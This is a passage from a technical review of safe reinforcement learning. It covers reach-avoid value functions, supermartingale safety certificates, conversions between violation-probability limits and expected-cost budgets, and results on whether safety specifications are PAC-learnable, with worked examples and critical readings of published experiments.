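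Their own backup makes entering the unsafe set count against the agent. With the signs reversed to match the convention used here, and values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it is

$$W(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{in the target},\\ -1 & \text{in the unsafe set},\\ \max\big\{-g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]\big\} & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

The function g is positive outside the target, so −g(s) sets a lower bound on the value of a dangerous state. The designer can vary this bound across the state space, for example with distance from the target, to give the network more information early in training. The backup is a contraction, so it has a unique fixed point. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever W(s) is positive, the success probability is at least W(s).

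The bound can be well below the true probability of arriving safely. Suppose the vehicle is one step from the dock, with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of hitting someone. With γ = 0.999, W is 0.999 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.80, because the probability of failure is subtracted from the probability of success. Xue's condition gives about 0.90. If the two outcomes are equally likely, W is zero, which is no use as a lower bound. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

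The formula averages before applying the floor, but the training targets use one sampled next state at a time, which amounts to averaging after applying the floor. This difference is harmless in this case. With a floor of −0.2 and averaging after the floor, the vehicle's value would be 0.9 × 0.999 − 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.88. The exact solution of this version also never exceeds the true success probability, because it is no higher than the value Xue's condition gives.

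Long tasks are a bigger problem. If the vehicle always succeeds after 500 steps, W is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The training algorithm, RAPCPO, therefore divides W by a compensation factor, the average of γ^N over successful runs. A second network learns this factor, which should be about 0.61 in the example, bringing the estimate back to 1.

The guarantee no longer holds after this correction, and Pan and colleagues say that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound. For example, if the true success probability were 0.8 and the network predicted a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.61, the corrected estimate would be 0.97. Their convergence result applies to the corrected training objective, so it does not show that the finished policy succeeds with probability p.

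### The tests and the tail-risk baselines

Pan and colleagues used three deterministic tasks and two with 10% random noise in the actions, Safety Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and Safety HalfCheetah. They set p to 0.5, a loose requirement for anything safety-critical. With the same amount of training, their method reached the target more often than RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for deterministic environments. The rates were 78% versus 62% in PointGoal, a navigation task, and 89% versus 74% in FixedWing, an aircraft task.

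The new backup also did much better than Xue's condition, even though both used the compensation factor. The share of runs that reached the target was 94% rather than 32% on Safety Hopper, and 80% rather than 44% on Safety HalfCheetah, which suggests that a looser bound can be a better training signal.

The baselines included CPPO, which limits the average cost of the worst runs (CVaR), and Sauté, which is designed to keep the cost of every run within budget. Pan and colleagues say both are too conservative and perform poorly whenever the agent incurs a cost at every step. Success rates can be calculated from the average costs they report for successful runs, failed runs and all runs. On PointGoal and FixedWing, this calculation gives 79% and 89% for their own method, close to the rates they report. The table uses the same calculation for the noisy tasks, where it is less accurate and gives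 RAPCPO 91% and 78% instead of the reported 94% and 80%.

| Method | Hopper: average cost | Hopper: implied success | HalfCheetah: average cost | HalfCheetah: implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 43 | 91% | 43 | 78% |
| RESPO | 73 | 95% | 82 | 84% |
| RC-PPO | 65 | 92% | 71 | 77% |
| CPPO | 69 | 52% | 57 | 37% |
| Sauté | 57 | 43% | 51 | 35% |

RAPCPO's clear advantage is its low energy use. The paper also claims higher success rates on the noisy tasks, but by this calculation RESPO succeeded at least as often, though it used 70% to 95% more energy.

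The poor results for CPPO and Sauté are weak evidence against tail constraints on safety. The constrained cost was mostly the effort of moving, so an agent could reduce it by standing still. Pan and colleagues also set the baselines' cost budget to the average cost that RAPCPO achieved, so CPPO had to keep the average of its worst runs below RAPCPO's overall average. They note that such strict constraints work well for avoiding unsafe regions, where only a few states incur a cost.

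The threshold p did not work as a precise setting either. On Safety Hopper, setting it to 0 produced a robot that barely moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success rates with a moderate increase in cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain. One reason is that inside the region the algorithm considers feasible, each update is designed to improve both cost and success, so success tends to end up above p. A designer who needs a 95% success rate should therefore test for it, whatever the value of p in training.

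### Proving a bound on the violation probability

A trained network's estimate of a violation probability can be too high or too low. A supermartingale certificate gives a bound on that probability that a computer can check. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or favors the house.

To prove that the violation probability is at most δ, the designer needs a function B of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state and is at least 1/δ in the unsafe set. Wherever B is at most 1/δ, its expected next value must also satisfy

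$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(s')\big]\le B(s).$$

With δ = 0.01, B starts at 1 or less and must reach 100 for a run to enter the unsafe set. The average of B across runs can't rise above its starting value. If more than 1% of runs reached 100, the average would exceed 1, because B is never negative in the other runs. So at most 1% of runs can enter the unsafe set, however long they last.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts 2 metres from the forklift lane on a very long floor. Each step takes it 1 metre further away with probability 0.9 and 1 metre closer with probability 0.1.

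| Distance from the lane | B |
|---|---|
| 0 m (in the lane) | 81 |
| 1 m | 9 |
| 2 m (start) | 1 |
| 3 m | 1/9 |

The expected next value from 2 metres is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1, which equals the current value, and the two are also equal at every other distance outside the lane. The chance of ever entering the lane is therefore at most 1/81, or about 1.2%, and in this case the bound is exact.

The proof covers an infinite horizon because the robot tends to move away and the risk fades. If the risk stays at 0.1% per step, a violation eventually occurs with probability 1, so no such function exists for δ = 0.01. B would have to fall by about 0.1 in every safe step to offset the chance of jumping to 100, and it would be negative after 11 steps. A certificate that also depends on the step number can still cover a shorter run. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*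 (2026) develops such functions for finite and infinite horizons. In this example, the probability of a violation within ten steps is just under 1%, so a 1% limit can be proved for ten steps but not for eleven.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy and a certificate B together as two neural networks. B must also fall by at least a small fixed amount on average at every step outside the target. Because B is non-negative, it cannot keep falling forever, so the run must eventually reach the target or a state where B is at least 1/δ. The bound therefore covers reaching the target as well as staying safe.

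A second program, the verifier, checks the conditions on a grid of states. At each grid point, it uses a slightly stricter version than the theorem requires, so that the theorem's conditions also hold between the points. If a check fails, the states involved go back into the training data and both networks train again. The loop ends when every check passes or the time runs out.

With a limit of three hours per task, the method proved a success probability of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. A simpler method, which trained a certificate for arrival and then worked out what it implied for safety, proved 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two and failed on the third. The best of these results still allows a violation probability of up to 6.7%, so none would satisfy a 1% limit.

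The true probabilities may be better than these bounds. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues later got a tighter bound from the same kind of certificate by also using how fast it can change. In their example, B can rise by at most 0.5 per step, so it needs about 200 steps to get from 1 to 100, while its expected value shrinks by 1% per step. This lowers the bound on failure from 1% to 0.01 × 0.99^200, or about 0.13%.

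These proofs need more information than most reinforcement-learning agents have. The verifier must be given how the system moves, how sharply its motion can change between nearby states, and the distribution of the noise, and the state space must be bounded. If the real floor is more slippery than the modeled one, the certificate doesn't apply to the real robot. The 2023 method also can't certify a success probability of exactly 1 when there is an unsafe set, because the required value 1/δ would be infinite.

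Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. Žikelić and colleagues could not certify any of the three policies when they started with little training and kept the policies fixed. When they let each policy change along with its certificate, they proved probabilities of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but they still could not certify a policy for the pendulum.

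The number of state dimensions remains a severe limit, as it is for the classical grid methods. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for systems that move in continuous time under random disturbances. It certified a success probability of at least 95% on all four systems for which it trained a controller, including a pendulum that had to swing upright with limited torque. But its method scales to at most five dimensions, while the agent in PointButton receives 76 sensor readings.

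## Converting one specification into the other

Most toolkits for safe reinforcement learning accept a budget on expected cost but not a limit on the violation probability. A designer who wants such a limit can restate it as a budget, and a designer who has a budget can restate it as an unsafe set. Some of these conversions are exact, while others rule out good policies or change the requirement.

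### Capping the expected number of unsafe steps

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. It is at least 1 in every run with a violation and 0 in every other run, so its average can't be lower than the share of runs with a violation:

$$\Pr_\pi(N\ge 1)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who needs a violation probability of at most δ can therefore assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, leave the cost undiscounted and set the budget for expected total cost to δ. Chow and colleagues use this inequality, a form of the union bound, to show that any policy within the budget also keeps the violation probability at or below δ.

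The guarantee can greatly reduce reward. Suppose the designer of the field robot wants at most 5% of episodes to include a violation and sets the budget to 0.05 expected unsafe steps.

| Policy | Reward | Violation probability | Meets the 0.05 limit? | Expected unsafe steps | Meets the 0.05 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | yes | 1.0 | no |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | no |
| C | 6 | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
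| 10% B, 90% C | 6.3 | 0.05 | yes | 0.05 | yes |

The budget rules out A, although A's violation probability is a fifth of what the designer would accept. The best remaining choice is to run B in 10% of episodes and C in the rest, which earns 6.3 instead of 10. By the designer's measure, this mixture is also less safe than A, because it enters the soft ground five times as often.

The expected count is the violation probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any:

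$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]=\Pr_\pi(N\ge1)\times\mathbb{E}_\pi[N\mid N\ge1].$$

The second factor is 1 for B and 100 for A, so the conversion is exact for B and a hundred times too strict for A. The conversion is least accurate when unsafe steps come in long runs, as they do when a robot gets stuck. A shorter time step makes this worse by increasing the number of unsafe steps. Raising the budget a hundredfold, to 5, would admit A, but it would also admit B, which has a violation in half of its episodes.

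Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on how much reward the conversion can cost. They use the fact that a run has at most T + 1 steps, so a policy with a violation probability of at most δ has at most δ(T + 1) expected unsafe steps. The violation limit therefore lies between two budgets, δ and δ(T + 1), which are 0.05 and 5 for the field robot. In terms of a count of unsafe steps, their result is

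$$R_{\text{budget}}\ \le\ R_{\text{limit}}\ \le\ R_{\text{budget}}+\lambda\,\delta\,T.$$

R_limit is the best expected reward under the violation limit, and R_budget is the best under the stricter budget. λ is the Lagrange multiplier at that stricter budget, measured in reward per expected unsafe step. The looser budget allows δT more unsafe steps, and each adds at most λ to the reward. The proof assumes the agent can represent any policy.

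For the field robot, replacing C with B adds 3 points of reward and 0.5 unsafe steps, so λ is 3 / 0.5 = 6. The upper bound on the loss is 6.3 + 6 × 0.05 × 99, or 36, which is too loose to be useful because none of the three policies earns more than 10. The bound is tighter when the budget is easy to meet, because λ is then small. At δ = 0, both requirements ban all unsafe steps, so the two best rewards are equal.

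### Charging only the first entry

Chow and colleagues also give an exact conversion for runs of limited length. They add a flag y to the state, which is 1 until the agent has entered the unsafe set and 0 from the next step onwards. The agent pays only while the flag is still 1:

$$\hat c_t=y_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\},\qquad y_0=1,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\notin U\}.$$

Suppose the robot drives into the patch at step 1, leaves at step 3 and drives back in at step 4.

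| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the patch? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total cost is 1 in any run with a violation and 0 in any other, so its expected value is the probability of a violation. A now meets a budget of 0.05 and B exceeds it, as the designer intended.

The cost must be computed before the flag changes to 0, and this order is easy to get wrong. If the flag changes first, at the moment of entry, every run has a total cost of zero. One line in Chow and colleagues' appendix contains this error, although their product formula and transition rule use the correct order.

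The flag has to be part of the state, because otherwise the cost of being in the patch would depend on the robot's history and the problem would no longer be a Markov decision process (MDP). If the designer knows the model and the number of states is finite, the extra computation is modest. A standard linear program for constrained MDPs has one variable for each pair of state and action, so a problem with 10,000 states and 5 actions has 50,000 variables without the flag and 100,000 with it.

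Geibel and Wysotzki get the same expected cost by ending the episode at the first violation. With a flag, the episode continues and the agent keeps earning reward, which suits a robot that can drive out of the mud and finish its job. Unsafe steps after the first add no cost, so a designer who also wants to limit time in the mud can add a second cost for every unsafe step, with its own budget.

The cost must also stay undiscounted, because discounting would shrink the cost of a late entry to almost nothing. Training on the flagged cost can be harder than training on a count, because the agent gets only one signal from a run in which it spends 100 steps in the mud.

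### Turning a budget into an unsafe set

The reverse conversion puts the remaining budget b in the state. It starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

$$b_0=d,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-c(s_t,a_t).$$

The unsafe set is every state where b, the limit d minus the cost so far, is below zero. Costs are never negative, so once b falls below zero it stays there, and a run enters the unsafe set exactly when its total cost exceeds d. If an electric car's state includes its battery charge, the charge already plays the role of b.

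With the earlier cap of 5 unsafe steps per episode, policy A enters the new unsafe set in 1% of episodes and B never does. Banning this set keeps every episode within the cap, while limiting the probability of entering it gives the chance constraint that Lu and Yi study. The agent can also adapt to the number of unsafe steps it has already taken, for instance by taking a muddy shortcut early and avoiding mud once it reaches the cap.

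This conversion caps the cost of each run, which is stricter than capping the average. To count discounted costs, the designer divides what is left by the discount factor after each step:

$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

With a budget of 10, a cost of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the remaining budget is (10 − 1) / 0.99, or about 9.09. Dividing by γ offsets the discount on costs from the next step onwards.

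The Sauté method from the previous section (Sootla et al., 2022) is designed to keep runs within budget in this way. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints*, it has to run the policy in the environment to track the budget. That is a problem for ships in the Singapore Strait, where an agent can't learn by trial and error but years of traffic records exist.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* develops budget-conditioned reachability, a method for such recorded data. It first ignores reward and learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. It then trains an ordinary reward-maximising agent that may take an action only if Q_C is within the remaining budget. The safety estimate doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier.

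Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough to enforce the original limit in a deterministic environment, but not in a random one. Suppose a ship with a budget of 1 can enter a channel at no immediate cost. Once inside, it has an even chance of meeting heavy traffic, in which case the minimum cost of getting through is 2. Otherwise the minimum is 0. The lowest expected cost is therefore 1, so the ship may enter. If it then meets traffic, it still has a budget of 1, but every way through costs at least 2.

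The method therefore replaces the subtraction with "soft budget-tracking":

$$b_{t+1}=V_C(s_{t+1})+\frac{b_t-Q_C(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where V_C is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. The agent gets enough budget for the cheapest way on from wherever it ends up, plus any budget it had to spare. Ignoring the discount, the ship gets a budget of 2 in traffic and 0 in the clear channel. The average is still 1, and the agent always has an action it may take.

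Soft tracking enforces the expected-cost budget, so it does not cap the cost of each run. The ship that meets traffic spends 2, twice its original budget. Soft tracking can also be stricter than the expected-cost budget. If the ship starts with 1.5, its budget becomes 2.5 in traffic and 0.5 in the clear channel. It might earn the most reward by spending 2 in traffic and 1 in the clear channel. That policy meets the expected-cost budget because it averages 1.5, but soft tracking forbids it because it spends more than 0.5 in the clear channel.

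In a small grid world, the method matched the best possible policy when movements were certain. When they were noisy, this strictness reduced its reward slightly, and it stayed within budget. On 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, its average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget. Of the four methods it was compared with, only CAPS also averaged below the budget in every group, but CAPS earned much less reward than this method on the driving tasks.

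These figures are still averages. On PointButton1, where a robot has to press buttons, the method's mean cost was 0.79 of the budget with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been well over budget. Despite the word "reachability" in the title, a designer who needs every run to stay within budget can't rely on the method for that.

### Splitting a budget into per-step limits

Wachi and colleagues claim in their survey that an expected budget reduces to limits on individual steps. Suitable limits exist because the designer can set the limit at each step t to ξ_t, the expected cost at that step under the best policy within the budget. The best policy meets these limits, and any other policy that meets them has an expected total cost within the budget.

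The limits are hard to find because the designer must first know the best policy. If the designer splits a budget of 0.6 expected unsafe steps evenly over 100 steps, the limit is 0.006 per step. Policy B meets that limit only if its brief entries are spread out over the episode.

The best choice within this budget is to run A in 20% of episodes and B in 80%. If B enters the unsafe set only at step 40, the right limits are 0.402 at that step and 0.002 at every other step. A designer is unlikely to guess these numbers without first solving the original problem.

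Chow and colleagues describe an even stricter rule from earlier work, which limits the cost at every state to the budget divided by the maximum length of a run. Any policy that obeys this rule meets the overall budget, but the rule may leave few good policies. If the only short route includes a state from which the robot usually slides into the mud, the rule excludes that route even if the robot seldom reaches that state.

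Their own method gives each state s a local budget L(s), which they call a Lyapunov function after a tool for proving that a physical system is stable. The local budget of the starting state must be at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

$$c(s)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(s')\big]\le L(s).$$

The cost of the current state plus the average local budget L of the next state can't exceed the current state's local budget. If this holds at every state, the expected total cost from the start is at most d. Chow and colleagues prove that L allows the best policy if it equals that policy's expected future cost from each state. They say it is generally unclear how to construct this L without first knowing the policy.

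In practice, the method starts with a policy that already meets the budget and divides the unused part of the budget among the steps. If that policy averages 0.2 unsafe steps in a 100-step episode and the budget is 0.6, an even split adds 0.004 to the allowance at each step. The agent improves its policy within these allowances, then repeats the process from the improved policy. Every policy produced this way meets the budget if the estimates are right. The allowances are proven to include a best policy only if the starting policy is already close to one, which is hard to check. A designer can therefore replace a budget with local limits safely, but the agent will usually earn less reward.

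### Training on the violation probability itself

A designer could also avoid conversion and train on the violation probability directly. Most algorithms need a gradient, which shows how a small change in the policy affects the quantity of interest. Chen and colleagues derive one for the probability that a run stays safe:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr_\pi(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[G\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

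Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and G is 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. Each term in the sum is the change in θ that makes the action taken at step t more likely. A safe run therefore makes all its actions more likely, and a run with a violation adds nothing to the gradient. Each action's credit depends on the whole run, including earlier steps, because good driving at step 80 cannot undo a violation at step 3. The usual gradient for reward credits each action only for rewards that come after it.

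This makes learning slow at first. If an untrained policy is safe in only 2% of runs, the other 98% contribute nothing to the safety part of the update. Chen and colleagues therefore derive a second version, which replaces G with the probability of staying safe from the next step onwards, as long as the run has been safe so far. The first-entry flag reappears here, since the weight drops to zero after a violation, but the steps before the violation now contribute, so the agent can still learn from an unsafe run.

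The second version needs an estimate of the probability of staying safe. In one test, Chen and colleagues computed it from the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. They prove that the weights on the actions vary less in total, but the proof leaves out the gradient terms that the weights multiply. They describe the lower variance of the full gradient estimate as an intuition.

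Their training algorithm also adjusts a Lagrange multiplier after each run. With δ = 0.05, a run with a violation raises the multiplier 19 times as much as a safe run lowers it, so the multiplier stays level on average when one run in twenty has a violation. They prove that the violation probability, averaged over all the policies produced in training, ends up at most δ. The proof assumes that every update finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier, and it doesn't bound the final policy's own violation probability.

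### The tests of direct training

The fairest comparison by Chen and colleagues uses a navigation task in which an agent has to reach a goal without touching five obstacles. They trained policies with many fixed weights on a safety reward, given either for each safe step or only for completely safe episodes. They then measured each policy's reward and share of safe episodes over 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the policies trained with the whole-episode safety reward generally earned more reward. The result was similar in a longer task with one large obstacle and a cruder type of policy.

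In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Chen and colleagues required its speed to stay below 0.9 throughout the episode, with a target of 95% safe episodes. They trained each method ten times and tested every trained policy in 200 episodes.

| Training method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0% |
| Violation probability, first gradient | 93.3% |
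| Violation probability, second gradient | 95.3% |

Only the agent trained with the second gradient reached the target on average, and its reward was close to the unconstrained agent's. The agents trained with the first gradient and with the cumulative constraint received similar rewards.

The test compares how well the training methods worked, so the 89.0% is weak evidence of what the best policy under a cumulative constraint could achieve, which is what the theorem compares across the two specifications. A policy that met the conservative budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps would be safe in at least 95% of episodes, so either training missed that budget or the test used a looser one. A looser budget might, for example, require 95% of steps to be safe, which would allow an average of 50 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

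Chen and colleagues also used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple robot (PointGoal1) or a car (CarGoal1) must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained ten policies per method and evaluated each five times.

| Task | Training method | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59% ± 14.00 |
| PointGoal1 | Cumulative constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39% ± 14.43 |
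| PointGoal1 | Violation probability | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30% ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1 | No constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88% ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1 | Cumulative constraint | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38% ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1 | Violation probability | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06% ± 2.02 |

In PointGoal1, the two constrained methods differ by about 1 point of reward, with spreads of about 6, which is weak evidence that either earns more. The difference in CarGoal1 looks much larger, but the spread in the safety figures suggests that the method with a cumulative constraint may have failed badly once and otherwise been about as safe as the other constrained method. If nine of its ten policies were safe 99.3% of the time and the tenth never was, the mean would be 89.4% and the standard deviation 29.8. Two complete failures out of ten would likewise reproduce the unconstrained result.

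It is also unclear what "safety" means in this table. If it were the percentage of safe episodes in 50 single-episode evaluations, every figure would be a multiple of 2%, but none of the six is. The figures may instead be percentages of safe steps, which would make them a poor test of the violation probability. The methods also use different learning algorithms, so the constraint isn't the only thing that differs between them.

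### The conservative conversion on real robots

Mestres and colleagues used a summed cost, a version of the conservative conversion, because direct limits stalled training. They used it to train a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this is the same as limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ.

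The humanoid's policy made 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, or 500 per episode, and δ was 0.1. An unsafe step therefore received a penalty of 0.9998 and a safe step a credit of 0.0002, so nine safe episodes offset one episode with a single unsafe step. Mestres and colleagues also reduced the credit near the edge of the safe region, which encouraged the robot to stay away from the edge.

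They trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which weakens the guarantee. They prove that the violation probability is then at most

$$\delta\times\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

| Robot | Steps per episode | δ | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 500 | 0.1 | about 3 |
| Drone | 1,000 | 0.05 | about 115 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for either robot. With a discount factor of 0.999, the humanoid's limit would have been about 0.13. Mestres and colleagues note that a designer can restore the guarantee by shrinking the allowance per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the allowance would have to be about 30 times smaller for the humanoid and 2,300 times smaller for the drone. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

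One reason may be that the training code did not weight the steps of an episode as the theorem does. It estimated the cost from short segments of 24 or 32 steps that could begin at any point in an episode, so a violation in the last second probably counted about as much as one in the first.

Their method needs no multiplier. It first computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if it satisfies the estimated safety constraint. Otherwise, it makes the closest update that does. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO and eventually earned similar reward. On the squatting task, it had fewer violations than with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian and earned more reward than with CPO. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied a lot between tasks.

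The drone learned to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. It kept a low violation rate throughout training and earned about as much task reward as ordinary PPO, which had more violations despite its own safety penalties. The violation rates for both robots count episodes with violations, not steps, so they are evidence about the probability of a violation even though training used a summed cost.

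Both robots then ran their policies on hardware without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These runs were demonstrations, so they don't show how often either robot would violate its limits outside the simulator.

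## Whether the specification can be learned from samples

An agent that learns by trial and error has information only about the transitions it has sampled. Those samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy for some safety specifications, but for others no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, however much computing power the designer has. Which case applies depends on how much weight the specification gives to events far in the future, not on whether it uses a cost or an unsafe set.

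### The guarantee

The usual standard for learnability is PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it by counting bad policies. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence level, such as 95%. The algorithm outputs a policy after every step of training, and a policy is bad if its value is more than ε below the best possible. With at least the chosen confidence, the algorithm must output no more than N bad policies in total, however long training lasts.

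The designer must be able to calculate N before training, from the tolerance, the confidence level, the size of the specification, and the number of states and actions. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for maximising discounted reward and therefore for minimising discounted cost.

The guarantee covers only MDPs with finitely many states, so it does not apply to most of the neural-network methods in the earlier sections. It is still a useful test of a specification, because if no algorithm can provide the guarantee in an MDP with only a few states, a better training method will not provide it either.

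In the results below, the agent's only task is to satisfy a safety specification, and a policy's value is the probability that a run never enters the unsafe set over an infinite horizon.

### A failure rate of zero or one in a million

A pump has two settings, and the agent picks one at every step. One setting never fails, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance per step of failing permanently. The agent doesn't know which is which. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example with an unspecified small probability.

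Over an infinite horizon, always using the safe setting has a value of 1, and always using the risky one has a value of 0, because the pump is certain to fail eventually. An agent that picks a setting by coin toss and keeps it has a value of 0.5 whichever setting is risky. No policy has a value above 0.5 in both cases, so none would meet a 1% limit on the violation probability in both.

The agent can test one of the settings. If it is the risky one, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is

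$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n,$$

which reaches 95% at about 3 million steps. A simulator could run that many, but the calculation uses the failure probability, which the agent doesn't have. If the true probability is one in a billion, 3 million steps have only a 0.3% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance takes 3 billion steps. Whatever number of tests the designer fixes in advance, a small enough failure probability will probably leave the agent with a spotless record for both settings.

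With a discounted cost, the agent hardly needs to tell the settings apart. If a failure costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected cost is about 0.0001 for the risky setting and 0 for the safe one, so both are nearly optimal for any tolerance above 0.0001. The discounted cost is learnable because a pump that is certain to fail eventually scores almost as well under it as one that never fails.

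### How discounting misranks policies

Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that no discounted reward preserves the optimal policies of every safety or reachability task. They define a reachability task as reaching a target and a safety task as staying out of an unsafe set forever. The designer chooses the rewards and the discount factor knowing the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Whatever the designer chooses, there are some transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest discounted reward differs from the one most likely to succeed.

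The proof uses a reachability task with two options. Suppose a robot must get to its charging dock and can either drive down a ramp or wait for a lift.

In the first case, the ramp always works and the lift never comes. The ramp is then the only way to succeed, so a valid reward must give the run down the ramp a higher total than waiting forever for the lift, by some amount g.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γ^t/(1 − γ), which is less than half of g when t is large enough.

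The final step changes the probabilities slightly. The lift now comes eventually, but so rarely that the robot will almost certainly wait for more than t steps, and the ramp carries a small risk of a fall that ends the run. Waiting for the lift succeeds with probability 1 and taking the ramp succeeds with slightly lower probability, so the lift is the better choice. But the ramp still has the higher expected discounted total, because the two totals have changed too little to close the gap between them.

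The argument holds even if the reward depends on everything that has happened so far. So although the first-entry flag from the previous section gives an exact conversion for runs of limited length, it cannot give one for a discounted reward over an infinite horizon.

Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety. Suppose a robot patrols a field indefinitely by one of two routes. The first has a 10% chance of putting it in the mud at the first step and no risk after that. The second has a 0.1% risk at every step, so the robot is certain to end up in the mud eventually. With a cost of 1 the first time the robot enters the mud, the expected discounted costs are as follows.

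| Discount factor | First route (10% risk, once) | Second route (0.1% per step) | Route with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.090 | second |
| 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.500 | first |

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 corrects the ranking, but only for this level of risk. If the second route had a risk of 0.01% per step, its cost at 0.999 would be 0.091 and it would again be ranked as the better route, although a violation would still eventually be certain. A designer who knew the risks could choose a suitable discount factor, but the risks are what the agent is supposed to learn.

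Some researchers change the environment along with the reward, for example by giving certain states a small chance of ending the run. According to Alur and colleagues, the known methods of this kind preserve the optimal policies only if a parameter is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. They also prove that if a method takes at most one step in the real environment for each step in the altered one, it cannot convert every safety task into a discounted one while keeping nearly optimal policies nearly optimal.

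### Long-run averages rank correctly

Discounting shrinks later rewards, so an obvious alternative is the long-run average reward per step. The agent gets 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 at every step after it, which again requires a flag. If a violation happens at step 1,000, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million, and it approaches zero. In a run without violations, it stays at 1. The expected long-run average therefore equals the probability of staying safe, and ranking policies by either gives the same order.

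This does not make safety learnable. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee for safety. An algorithm with that guarantee for long-run averages would also have it for safety, so no such algorithm can exist.

### Why no algorithm has the guarantee for safety

The proof refutes a supposed guarantee with a pair of environments. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to output at most a million bad policies for the pump. Suppose also that the risky setting fails with a probability of one in 20 million per step, and consider the first 2,000,001 policies the algorithm outputs.

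If the first setting is the safe one, the promise means that, with a probability of at least 90%, most of these policies are nearly optimal for that case. The probability of no failure in the first 2,000,001 steps is also at least 90%, so both happen with a probability of at least 80%. The same is true if the second setting is the safe one.

As long as no failure occurs, the agent gets the same data in both cases, which is also the data it would get from a pump that never fails on either setting. On such a pump, there would therefore be at least an 80% chance that most of the policies the algorithm outputs suit the first case, and at least an 80% chance that most suit the second. No policy suits both cases, so these two outcomes cannot occur together and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, which makes the promise impossible to keep. The same argument applies to a larger N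 if the failure is made rarer.

Safety over an infinite horizon is hard to learn from samples because it is extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. An agent could estimate every probability to within one in a million and still choose a setting with a value of 0 when a value of 1 was available. Discounted values change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly.

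The result concerns the worst possible environment. Alur and colleagues point out that learning from logical specifications often works well in practice, perhaps because realistic environments have additional structure. Even so, a designer who wants a pump never to fail can't be sure it won't just because it never failed in training.

### Which goals are learnable

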